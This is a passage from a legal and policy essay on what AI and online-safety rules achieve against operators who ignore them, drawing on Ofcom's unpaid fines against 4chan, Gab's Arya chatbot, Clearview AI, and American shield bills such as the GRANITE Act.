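# What AI rules accomplish against actors who openly intend to ignore them

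## The objection that lawbreakers ignore the law, and whom it concerns

Most laws on artificial intelligence place duties on the operator, the person or company that runs an AI service or website. An operator may have to assess risks before launch, stop users from generating certain images, check ages, or answer a regulator's questions. Lawmakers expect most operators to comply, since most have offices, bank accounts and customers they want to keep. A few have announced that they will not, and others hide who they are or where their money is. Critics of AI regulation point to both groups and conclude that the rules bind only operators who would have behaved well without them.

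AI-specific statutes are new, so the history of open defiance comes mostly from older rules for websites and forums, covering online safety, intimate images, privacy and copyright. That history applies fairly well to online chatbots and image generators, which, like any website, need a domain name, a host and usually a way to take payment. It is a poor guide to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, because there may be no service left to fine or block once people run their own copies.

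### The argument and its weak step

The objection has three steps:

1. A rule achieves something against a person only if that person obeys it.
2. Some operators will not obey.
3. So the rule achieves nothing against those operators.

The objection is often right to predict disobedience. An operator who announces a refusal to comply may well mean it, and one who hides has gone to some trouble to be able to refuse. But the objection also depends on the claim that rules work only when the people they address obey them, which is false even of ordinary law. The statute on burglary allows the police to arrest a burglar and a court to imprison him even though he disobeyed it.

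Legal theorists have long attributed several functions to law, few of which require the wrongdoer to obey. *The Functions of Law* (1998) says people commonly credit law with guiding behaviour, maintaining order, settling disputes and providing benefits and services. Green (2009), in *Legal Positivism*, similarly describes the social order found in every human society as including deterrence, dispute resolution and the encouragement of approved behaviour. Van Roermund (2015) takes the narrower view that law exists to end or prevent socially disruptive conflicts by authoritative decision, and ending a conflict need not mean solving it. A ruling against an absent defendant fits that description fairly well, if someone enforces it.

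For AI services, there are at least six ways in which a rule can have effects without the operator's obedience:

- Courts and regulators can take an operator's money, and criminal courts can take liberty. They need assets or a person within reach. An operator with nothing that such a court can seize is judgment-proof.
- Lawmakers can bind third parties. Online services depend on intermediaries such as app stores, web hosts, cloud providers, domain registrars and payment processors, and a court with the right powers can order these companies to withdraw. Legislators can also make an intermediary answerable for failing to withhold its service, which lawyers call gatekeeper liability.
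- Officials gain powers that they would otherwise lack. A police officer who takes away a server without legal authority commits a wrong herself. With a warrant she is doing her job.
- Victims gain a claim of their own. If the operator receives proper notice and stays away, the court can enter a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who did not appear.
- Legislators can settle what counts as proof. Under a presumption, a court treats a fact as proved until the other side produces evidence against it, so an operator who says nothing loses the point.
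- Everyone else can take guidance. Investors, engineers, advertisers and rival operators read the law too, and a business that they avoid is harder to run.

All of this can happen without the operator's cooperation, but someone else has to act, such as a bank, a registrar, a bailiff or a foreign judge. The first premise therefore needs rewriting. A rule achieves something against a person only if someone within the law's reach obeys it and controls something that person needs or values.

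A better objection is that a rule can be enforced and still change little. The operator's bank account may be empty, moving to a new host may take only a day, and users may follow the service to its new address. Such movement by users or operators is called displacement. Whether enforcement changes little is a factual question, and the answer can differ between a fine, an app store removal and an arrest.

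People who press the objection also tend to conclude that legislators should not bother with the rule at all. That conclusion needs another premise, about how much the rule burdens the operators who comply and what the public gains from their compliance. Similarly, the fact that some drivers ignore a speed limit is not much evidence for or against having it, because its value also depends on how it affects other drivers.

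### Ordering conduct beforehand and responding afterwards

Some rules set out what operators must do before anything has gone wrong, and others set out what officials or victims may do afterwards. Britain's Online Safety Act contains both. Since March 2025, providers have had to assess the risk that people in the UK will meet illegal content on their services and take steps to reduce it (Ofcom, 2025). The objection is strongest against a duty like this, because a risk assessment cannot protect anyone if the provider never writes it. But ignoring the duty also gives Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, grounds for a penalty. It can impose one on a provider for not handing over the assessment, as it did when it fined the message board 4chan, without first finding a victim or proving an injury.

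An operator can also block a country's users instead of following its rules. Four file-sharing services that Ofcom was investigating over child sexual abuse material blocked UK visitors rather than adopt the safety measures in Ofcom's codes, and Ofcom closed the cases. A suicide forum also blocked UK visitors and, after further contact with Ofcom, took down a message to them that promoted ways around the block. Ofcom says that blocks like these have "significantly reduced" the likelihood of exposure in the UK, but it published no visitor figures to support this. None of these services was an AI company. The operator of a hosted chatbot could block UK visitors just as easily, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot block the use of copies already on other people's computers.

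### Four kinds of actor

Those who offer AI "without rules" have quite different relationships to the law, so the objection fits some of them much better than others. News coverage tends to lump them together.

A defiant operator is identifiable and says openly that it will not comply. Gab, an American social network popular on the far right, is a clear example. *US platform Gab 'can expect enforcement'* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that Gab turned down an advisory letter from Ofcom in March 2025 and promised to "reject any law that compels censorship". Ofcom answered that providers who fail to protect UK users from illegal content can expect enforcement. In a reply to Ofcom, Gab's lawyers argued that it is a US company with no presence abroad, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its right to serve political opinion to anyone, anywhere, from American servers. Gab's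 chief executive posted the reply on X, and The Spectator Australia quotes it. The objection has some force here, because Ofcom has no obvious way to collect money from Gab even though it knows who runs the company and where to find it.

Whether Gab then left the UK is less certain. In October 2025 a member of the public wrote to Ofcom that its "actions/ threats" had driven Gab out of the country. Ofcom's reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2025), confirms that the regulator holds its letter to Gab but neither accepts nor disputes the claim. If the requester was right, the Act changed what British users could reach even though Gab never complied. The dispute concerned Gab's social network, not its chatbot, so it is evidence about how the company treats foreign regulators and only indirectly about AI.

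Concealed operators break the rule without announcing it, and they hide their identity or their assets. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes a cybercrime group, Storm-2139, that sold illicit access to Microsoft's AI service to customers who wanted fake sexual images of celebrities. Such sellers have good reason to stay anonymous, as do the people behind many nudification services, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. San Francisco's city attorney has sued some of these services. The first difficulty in enforcing a rule against concealed operators is finding out who they are.

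Some companies challenge a rule in court, as xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has done in suing Minnesota. In a press release, a lawsuit and a declaration of defiance can sound alike because both call the law unconstitutional, but a litigant asks a court to strike the rule down or suspend it and is bound by the ruling. Counting such a company as a lawbreaker while its case is pending assumes that it will lose and then disobey, and the objection applies to it only if both happen.

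The last group consists of companies whose products are legal but that critics think should be illegal. The complaint that "the law doesn't stop them" is accurate, but it is irrelevant to whether lawbreakers ignore the law, because no legislature has told these companies to stop.

### Offensive and lawful

In the United States this group is large, because the First Amendment generally prevents the government from punishing speech for the opinion in it. The narrow exceptions include incitement to imminent violence, true threats, defamation and child sexual abuse material. Holocaust denial is lawful in the United States, though public denial can be a crime in Germany. How far First Amendment protection extends to model-generated text is a newer question, but an American company that sells a bigoted chatbot starts from a strong legal position.

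Americans who want a law against politically biased chatbots also have to consider who would enforce it. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that in 2025 Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies for evidence that the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. It also reports that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, then threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over what their chatbots said about President Trump. An official with the power to punish one chatbot for its politics could use that power against others. The Trump administration's own order against "woke AI", discussed in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, limits which language models the federal government may buy, so it does not bind a company that does not want federal customers.

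Observers can easily mistake a lawful product for a lawless one, as a service called Uncensored AI shows. Jason Dick and Troy Weber founded it in Omaha, Nebraska, in February 2023, and it advertises "unfiltered information" on controversial topics. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information sources, studied how people used it, and Thomas and Schumann (2026) report the findings for the broadcaster Euronews in *Uncensored AI*. The chatbot had produced false claims about the 2020 US election, the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk and the attempts on Trump's life. Conservative influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X then posted screenshots of such answers to support those claims. The follower count doesn't measure how many people use the chatbot or believed what they saw.

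Thomas and Schumann also ran their own tests with common European conspiracy theories. The chatbot usually endorsed them, including Holocaust denial, though the same question sometimes brought a more careful answer. Nearly all of this would be lawful speech if a person said it in the United States, but some of it could be criminal if a person published it in Germany, where a prosecutor would still have to show that the operator is responsible for what the model wrote. The same company may therefore face no rule at home and a possible rule abroad, and the question of whether it will obey arises only abroad.

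"Uncensored" is a sales term that doesn't show whether a tool is legal. It can describe a chatbot with rude opinions, as well as a tool that helps with fraud or makes sexual images of real people without their consent, which many legislatures have banned. The word also causes mix-ups. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* is about a language model unrelated to the Omaha service. Rinaldo Nazzaro, whose group Canada lists as a terrorist organisation, had recommended the model on Gab and Telegram. He has few followers there, the posts drew little response, and the reporters had seen no evidence of what, if anything, his followers did with the model.

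### Gab AI and Arya

Gab has been unusually frank about its purposes. In January 2023 its founder and chief executive, Andrew Torba, complained that every AI system the company had tried had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". He called for Christians to enter the AI arms race and proposed a "based" system with no "hate speech" filters. ("Based" is online slang for unapologetically right-wing.) Thalen's *‘Based AI’* recounts that Torba presented the project as a spiritual battle, saying that Silicon Valley would otherwise suppress the truth of God's word. Gab's first product was an image generator, and chatbots followed in early 2024. On his podcast, in *Reclaiming Reality*, Torba said the company had its own model, "uncensored, of course".

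That model is Arya. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in 2025, Torba told Gab's users that what had been a "temporary bug" in Grok was a "foundational feature" of Arya. *Gab AI*, a study by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, quotes the remark. The group believes Gab left out or overrode the usual safeguards, but it inferred this from Arya's answers, since Gab has not published how it trained the model.

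In autumn 2025, the Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times in separate conversations. Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both the economic and the social scale. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's network Truth Social, scored on the left even though it cited conservative outlets. Arya's three answers were inconsistent on 42.5% of 80 questions, and it often garbled the wording of the options. Torba seems to have built roughly the chatbot he said he would, though not very well.

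Arya's reach was modest. Gab opened it to public questions on X on 12 July 2025, and within a few weeks users had tagged it in more than 92,000 posts and received over 56,000 replies. Grok had 44 million tags, though over a longer period. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate counts 9 million impressions for Arya, or about 100 for each post that tagged it and 160 for each reply. An impression means that a post appeared on a screen, whether or not anyone read it. The group's tracking system placed about a quarter of Arya's posts under antisemitism, Jewish culture and Israel, but it sorts posts by topic, so the share that was actually antisemitic could be lower.

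Gab therefore belongs in two of the four groups. It openly defies Ofcom, but Arya's opinions are mostly lawful speech under American law, and Torba does not defy that law by selling them. Arya's audience on X also depended on X's willingness to carry the account, which Torba's convictions and lawyers could not guarantee.

### FuehrerLLM and the question of scale

FuehrerLLM is a more extreme but much less developed project. Sarah Womer, an open-source intelligence analyst, found it and described it in February 2026 as an attempt to build an AI system dedicated to Nazi ideology. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026), which summarises her findings, reports that the project was at an early stage. Its makers sought recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina, combined the language model with a gaming environment, and planned to use cryptocurrency. The journal interprets the cryptocurrency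 plan as preparation for being cut off by ordinary companies, a lesson from earlier action against extremists' finances.

If that reading is right, the makers expected pressure on their suppliers and planned around one form of it, so they did not think they could escape the law just by ignoring it. Cryptocurrency would help if a payment processor closed their account, but not if a host deleted their files or if police pursued an organiser in Germany, where distributing Nazi propaganda is a crime. In the United States, much of the same propaganda would be protected speech. Small Wars Journal calls the project a warning sign, which seems fair, but its account gives no figures for users or money raised, and it describes a plan for a recruitment system rather than a working one.

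A chatbot that talks like Hitler doesn't require a dedicated project either. Swindle, in *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews*, reports that the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors extremists, had found several custom chatbots of this kind, including one named "Fuhrer AI". In the same period, the Anti-Defamation League tested 17 downloadable models with antisemitic and dangerous requests and found their safeguards generally weaker than those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Microsoft's downloadable Phi-4 scored 0.84 for its guardrails, higher than the 0.75 scored by OpenAI's newer, closed GPT-5. Someone who adapts a downloaded model for private use may have no customers, no host and no payment account. Most of the six ways a rule can work without being obeyed then hardly apply, and the person may not be breaking any law.

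Ideological operators attract attention partly because they want it. Neves, who tracks extremist networks for the research organisation Moonshot, found in June 2026 that extremists were taking up AI in a more organised way than before, but remained "significantly behind" cybercriminals in the sophistication and scale of their use. Neves also warned that the two groups increasingly share members and tools, and that criminals use extremist channels to sell AI products for harassment and extortion. These sellers do not publish manifestos against regulators, and at least one presents itself online as an ordinary software company, with subscription tiers and a sign-in page.

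## Fines that the operator refuses to pay

Defiant operators such as Gab and 4chan are easy for Ofcom to find, but collecting a fine from one is much harder.

### From information request to seizure

A fine under Britain's Online Safety Act can go through seven stages. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) shows the early stages in a real case, and Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains the later ones.

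1. Ofcom sends the operator an information notice, asking for something such as its risk assessment or its worldwide revenue. Ignoring the notice is itself a breach.
2. If Ofcom suspects a breach, it issues a provisional notice with its reasons and gives the operator time to reply. 4chan had ten working days.
3. In a confirmation decision, Ofcom sets the fine. The maximum is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also order the operator to fix the problem by a certain date and add a penalty for each day of delay.
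4. The operator gets at least 28 days to pay.
5. If no money arrives, Ofcom asks a UK court to confirm that the operator owes the fine as a debt.
6. Bailiffs can then seize and sell the operator's UK assets.
7. If there are no UK assets, Ofcom has to find assets or responsible people abroad, serve legal papers on them, and persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment.

Ofcom can complete the first four stages even if the operator ignores them, because it can reach a decision without the operator's help. From the fifth stage on, Ofcom depends on courts, and in the seventh those courts have no obligation to help it. Some operators deliberately make the seventh stage harder by incorporating in countries whose company registers record very little about owners.

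The same division would apply to AI companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so bailiffs would have something to seize. Against a small American chatbot company with no British office or bank account, Ofcom would go straight to the last stage.

### When a bigger fine makes no difference

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice. The offender compares the gain from the offence with the expected punishment, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. In this model, a government that catches few offenders can compensate with larger fines.

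Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), worked out what happens when the offender cannot pay. People cannot lose more money than they have. Someone who might cause £1 million of harm but owns £50,000 will therefore take about as much care as if the harm were £50,000. Applied to a fine, the two ideas give a condition for when a purely self-interested operator complies:

C < p × min(F, A) + L

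C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator succeeds in enforcing the fine, F is the fine, and A is the value of the assets that the regulator can reach. The term min(F, A) is the smaller of F and A. L is everything else that the operator expects to lose by refusing, such as access to a market.

Suppose age checks would cost an operator £60,000, and all it has to lose is £100,000 in a British bank account. If Ofcom has a 50% chance of enforcing a fine, a fine of £100,000 has an expected cost of £50,000. A fine of £18 million has the same expected cost, because Ofcom can collect only what is in the account. The operator would ignore either fine. Raising the chance of enforcement to 70% would work better than raising the fine, because the expected cost would then be £70,000, which is more than the cost of age checks.

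If the operator has no assets within reach, A is zero and the chance of enforcement no longer matters either. The operator then complies only if L is bigger than C. A rich operator can be in this position, because A includes only the assets that a court willing to act can seize.

The condition also assumes that the operator has no wish to disobey for its own sake. Some ideological operators do, and defiance may bring them subscribers, donations or admiration as well. If V is the value of all this to the operator, the condition becomes:

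C + V < p × min(F, A) + L

A fine can raise V, because the operator can publicly refuse to pay it. Free legal help lowers L. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, says that the American lawyers who opposed Ofcom were "working for free", so 4chan has avoided one of the usual costs of fighting a regulator.

### Who has paid Ofcom

The best figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers. Two of the providers had paid, and Ofcom had received £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

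This is a poor result, but an early one. In March 2026 City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* put the total at nearly £3 million, so more than half of the £7 million was under seven months old when Griffiths wrote. One fine of £730,000 dated from 4 September and could not have been due before 2 October. The mix of companies also matters. Griffiths explained that Ofcom had started with small services that posed specific risks, nearly all of them based overseas, and that it expected larger firms to be more likely to pay.

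Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee. The political website Guido Fawkes, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), reported from the hearing that nine fines remained unpaid, four of the sites had blocked UK visitors, and three were running unchanged. (Guido Fawkes counted eleven fines and Griffiths counted eleven providers, so the nine unpaid fines presumably belong to nine providers.) If these numbers are right, about a quarter of the providers that Ofcom has fined have not paid, blocked UK visitors or changed anything, and they fit the objection best.

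Some fines go unpaid because of legal delays rather than defiance. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the American technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin. It has levied about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is under 0.5%, an even smaller share than Ofcom's, although these companies have offices and bank accounts in Ireland. An Irish court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay it, which can take years. Ireland may well receive most of the money eventually, but much of what Ofcom is owed will probably never be paid.

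### 4chan against Ofcom

4chan is an American message board where people post anonymously. On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent it an information notice asking for its assessment of the risk from illegal content, and a later notice asked for its worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither. Ofcom opened an investigation in June and issued a provisional notice in August. 4chan replied that the First Amendment protected it and that Ofcom had not served its papers properly.

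The same month, 4chan's company and Lolcow, which runs the forum Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They asked the court to declare Ofcom's demands unenforceable under American law and permanently bar enforcement of the Act in the United States, according to Hugo's *4chan Challenges Ofcom’s Jurisdiction under the UK’s Online Safety Act*.

Ofcom went ahead while the suit was pending. It fined 4chan £20,000 on 13 October 2025 for ignoring the two requests, and a further £520,000 on 19 March 2026 for three other breaches. The daily penalties had upper limits, so the most that 4chan could owe from both decisions is easy to work out:

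| Breach | Fixed fine | Daily penalty | Most the daily penalty could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring two information requests | £20,000 | £100 | £6,000 |
| No age checks to keep children from pornography | £450,000 | £500 | £30,000 |
| No adequate assessment of illegal content risks | £50,000 | £200 | £12,000 |
| No explanation in the terms of service of how users are protected | £20,000 | £100 | £6,000 |
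| Total | £540,000 | | £54,000 |

Byrne had answered the first fine with a joke about a hamster. He answered the second with an AI-generated cartoon of a giant hamster, joking that the fine was too large for the first hamster's cage. In his letter, he reminded Ofcom that Britain had lost the American Revolutionary War and added, "We are not in the mood to discuss the matter further". He also argued that 4chan operates only in the United States and breaks no law there.

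On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit. The main reason, according to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026), was that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally bars people from suing foreign governments and their agencies in American courts. The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, but Contreras held that Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses do not do. He wrote that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights.

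Ofcom therefore won the case, but the opinion also suggested that it would have trouble collecting the fines. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes passages in which Contreras noted that Ofcom would probably have to come to the United States to collect, and that 4chan could then raise its objections. Contreras added that American courts might be receptive to them. These remarks are obiter dicta, meaning that the ruling did not depend on them and later courts need not follow them. In October Dawes told the Commons committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne took this as an admission of defeat and declared the matter over "for all practical purposes". He is an advocate with a cause, and Dawes was speaking conditionally, but Ofcom does not seem to have a promising way to collect.

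4chan has a serious argument for refusing to pay. It has no staff or servers in Britain, and people there choose to visit an American website. If any country could fine a website's owner because its residents can open a page, a small forum would have to study the laws of nearly 200 countries or follow the strictest. American users would then lose speech that their own constitution protects. Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan at home, but he objects to Britain requiring an American company to help.

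Ofcom's answer starts from 4chan's own sales material. The site told advertisers that it had more than 20 million unique visitors a month and that over 7% of its users were British, the second-largest share after Americans, according to the court's summary in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). That would be roughly 1.4 million people in the UK each month. A company that uses its British audience to sell advertising participates in the British market. Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's director of enforcement, compared 4chan to a foreign toy maker, which may not sell unsafe toys to British children even if its factory is abroad.

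Britain can reasonably make rules for services that seek a British audience, and the United States can reasonably decline to collect the fines. These positions are compatible, which resolves much of the dispute. The First Amendment argument is also stronger against some parts of the fine than others. Most of the £520,000 concerned age checks for pornography, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires such checks on sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. 4chan may not meet that threshold, but American law does allow requirements similar to the one behind most of the fine.

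### Why American courts leave foreign fines uncollected

American courts enforce many foreign judgments, including most ordinary commercial ones. If an English court orders a New York company to pay a supplier, the supplier can usually collect in New York. Ofcom has two problems that the supplier does not.

The older one is a rule against enforcing another country's penalties. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court said the test is whether the law's purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to give a private person a remedy. An Ofcom fine looks penal by that test, because Ofcom imposes it for breaching a public duty and the money goes to the Treasury, as Ofcom noted when it announced the first 4chan fine. None of it compensates 4chan's users. The widely adopted model statute on foreign money judgments also excludes fines and penalties. Contreras raised the rule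 although neither side had argued it, but said only that American courts "are not necessarily required" to enforce penal judgments.

American courts also generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that would violate the Constitution. Contreras cited *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff* (1995), in which a federal court in Washington refused to enforce a British judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet First Amendment standards.

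The rule about penalties would probably matter more to most AI companies, because it does not depend on whether a court treats a chatbot's output as protected speech. It would apply to a British fine on an American image generator for skipping a risk assessment, even if nobody's expression were at stake. The rule doesn't protect assets the company keeps in Britain, though, and a third country where it has money might not follow the same rule.

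### American shield bills

Several American legislators want to write this reluctance into law. The best-known proposals are called the GRANITE Act (Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion). Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* traces the idea to Byrne, who published a model bill after Ofcom invoked its immunity in the 4chan case. The bill included damages of $10 million for each act of foreign censorship.

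Wyoming came closest to passing a version. Its bill barred the state from recognising foreign judgments that punished protected expression, and let people sue the foreign governments responsible for $1 million per violation or 10% of their US revenue, whichever was greater. The bill did not override those governments' immunity under federal law, so the right to sue might have been of little use. The chairman of the committee that handled the bill reportedly said he could not explain what it would accomplish. The state House passed it by 46 votes to 12 on 23 February, according to the official history, Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026). It reached the Senate floor on 3 March, but the Senate did not take it up.

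Byrne's *The Diet GRANITE Act* (2026) then proposed a milder version with no right to sue foreign governments and no personal penalties for state employees who help them. A Wyoming legislative committee has a working draft along these lines for 2027 but has not approved it for introduction. The draft, *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (Wyoming Legislature, 2026), would bar state courts from enforcing a foreign fine if protected expression was a "substantial factor" in it. It would also bar state officials from helping to serve papers, gather evidence or extradite anyone in such cases.

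The federal GRANITE Act was before both the House and the Senate in October 2026, and in mid-November *The GRANITE Act* (Inserra, 2026) still described what the bill "would" do. It would bar every federal and state court from enforcing a foreign censorship order. According to *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (R Street Institute, 2026), it would also remove foreign governments' immunity in these cases, but a company that sued could win only a declaration that the order was unenforceable. A rival bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity too.

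For 4chan, the federal bill would mostly confirm what Contreras had already suggested. The main difference is that 4chan could ask for its declaration now instead of waiting for Ofcom to sue. In the deterrence condition, a shield law sets A to zero for assets in the United States, where it was already close to zero. Such a law does less for large companies. *GRANITE ACT* (Alexandersson, 2026) points out that the biggest social networks have subsidiaries in Europe, often in Ireland, and that European regulators could still collect from those.

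The bills would also cover AI services unevenly. A foreign fine for a chatbot's political opinions would probably qualify for protection, if courts treat those opinions as protected speech. A fine for generating child sexual abuse material, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, should not qualify. Many requests would fall in between. Wyoming's own staff warned in comments on the draft that deciding whether a foreign case rests on protected expression could require constitutional analysis that individual state employees would struggle to do. A cautious official might then refuse to help with a foreign investigation of a nudification service that no American court would protect.

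### What changed without payment

Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the regulator's purpose was "genuinely changing behaviours" (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026). Ofcom has an obvious motive to say so, having collected 2% of its fines, but he is right that payment is a poor measure of success. A fine that makes an operator add age checks has achieved its main purpose even if the operator never pays.

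Some operators did change their services. On 4 September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering an information request, and announced that the site had since introduced the checks (Ofcom, 2026). The provider may have been reacting to the investigation or the threat of a block as much as to the fine. The file-sharing services 1Fichier and Gofile adopted software that recognises known child abuse images after Ofcom raised concerns with them, and Ofcom took no further action against either. The file-sharing cases show that enforcement can change a service without a fine, but neither operator was defiant, and both had co-operated with Ofcom from the start.

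Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. If that is roughly right, about 2% of the platforms openly defied a regulator that had little prospect of collecting from them in an American court. He may not know about operators that quietly ignored the orders, and platforms that did not refuse may not have complied. Still, the number comes from Ofcom's most determined opponent, and it suggests that the operators in the headlines are unusual.

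Other services blocked British visitors, an option that the deterrence condition leaves out because it compares only complying with refusing. An operator will tend to do this when its British audience is worth less to it than the cost of complying and less than the expected cost of refusing. Four file-sharing services and a suicide forum did so in 2025, as did four of the sites in Guido Fawkes's count. Gab may have done the same. The first known pressure on it was an advisory letter, so if it did leave, it would be an example of withdrawal under the threat of enforcement rather than of a fine that worked.

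Whether withdrawal counts as success depends on the rule's purpose. The Online Safety Act is meant to protect people in the UK, and a site that blocks UK visitors reaches fewer of them. The block also suits an operator like Gab, which gives up British users but does not have to moderate anything. British adults lose access to lawful material on the same site. Anyone can get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a visitor appear to be in another country, and the operator can remove the block whenever it likes.

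Ofcom can ask a court for a business disruption measure, an order that makes other companies block a site or cut off its income, but only while the site is breaking its duties. Non-payment alone is not enough, so an operator can run without age checks for months, receive a fine, block British visitors and keep the money. Griffiths was worried about this and suggested letting courts make these orders over unpaid fines. That would raise L for operators with no assets in Britain, but it would do little to an operator that had given up its British audience for good.

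An AI service's withdrawal from Britain protects people there mainly when the potential victims are its own users. If a chatbot encourages its users to harm themselves, blocking British visitors protects most of the British people at risk. The same block by a nudification service stops its British customers, who may be most of the people likely to target a British woman, but someone in another country can still upload her photograph and send the result to her colleagues.

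There is also little evidence so far that these changes have helped the public much. In November 2026 the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Children spend most of their time online on large platforms, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of fines on small pornography sites and forums. But Ofcom can't yet point to a national improvement that would make up for the unpaid fines.

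Ofcom's experience will soon be more relevant to AI, because British ministers want the Act to cover AI chatbots more fully. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Parliament has already given the government power to bring AI services within the Act's scope for illegal AI-generated content, and that the Act's own supporters call its enforcement a "paper tiger". Chatbot operators without British assets would face the same seven stages as 4chan, and Ofcom would have the same trouble with the last one.

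### Clearview AI

Privacy regulators have already tried to fine an AI company that has few assets within their reach. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them, and lets police forces search the photographs using facial recognition. Regulators in several European countries concluded that this broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, of which the UK kept its own version after Brexit.

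Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not obeyed the first decision, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million. The Austrian privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that Clearview had ignored the EU decisions and that the authorities had found no way to enforce them, so Clearview has probably paid little or nothing. The French case illustrates Shavell's problem, because adding €5.2 million has no effect if the regulator cannot collect the original €20 million.

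In Britain, by contrast, Clearview has contested its fine. The Information Commissioner fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) covers the appeals. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal largely revived the Commissioner's case, finding among other things that Clearview's work related to its clients' monitoring of people's behaviour. The GDPR can apply to a company outside the UK if its work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside the UK. Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

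Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour. It also argues that part of its work falls outside British law because its customers are foreign governments engaged in policing and national security. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case on the Commissioner's side, replied that governments may have such an exemption but that a private contractor cannot rely on it. Clearview is therefore litigating what the law covers in Britain, while in the EU it is closer to a defiant operator.

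The deletion order may explain better than the money why Clearview would spend four years fighting a fine that it could probably ignore. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the court an order to delete data could end its business. A company may say such things to win sympathy, and a British court could not easily check a database in the United States. But Clearview sells to police forces, and some of them may hesitate to buy from a supplier that is openly breaking a court order. That would be part of L, and it does not depend on anyone seizing a bank account. A chatbot company with anonymous individuals as customers would have much less to fear from such an order.

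European authorities and campaigners have since begun to target the people who run the company. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, though some headlines described it as criminal charges. Personal liability would give directors more reason to comply, because they have their own savings and may want to travel. noyb pointed out that Clearview's executives would be most exposed if they came to Europe.

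## Civil suits against absent or penniless defendants

Any fine an operator pays goes to the state. Someone whose photograph a nudification service has turned into a fake nude may want compensation or a court order that takes the service offline, and either requires a civil suit. The operators of such services often don't appear in court. An American judge can still rule against them, but the victim may never receive any money.

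### How a case proceeds without the defendant

A plaintiff who doesn't know who runs a website can sue an unnamed "Doe" and ask the court for permission to demand records from companies that dealt with the site, such as its domain registrar. Once she has a name, she needs to have the legal papers formally delivered to the defendant, a step called service of process. Courts are strict about this because people cannot defend a case they have never heard of. If the defendant receives the papers and does not respond, the judge generally accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, except those about the amount of damages.

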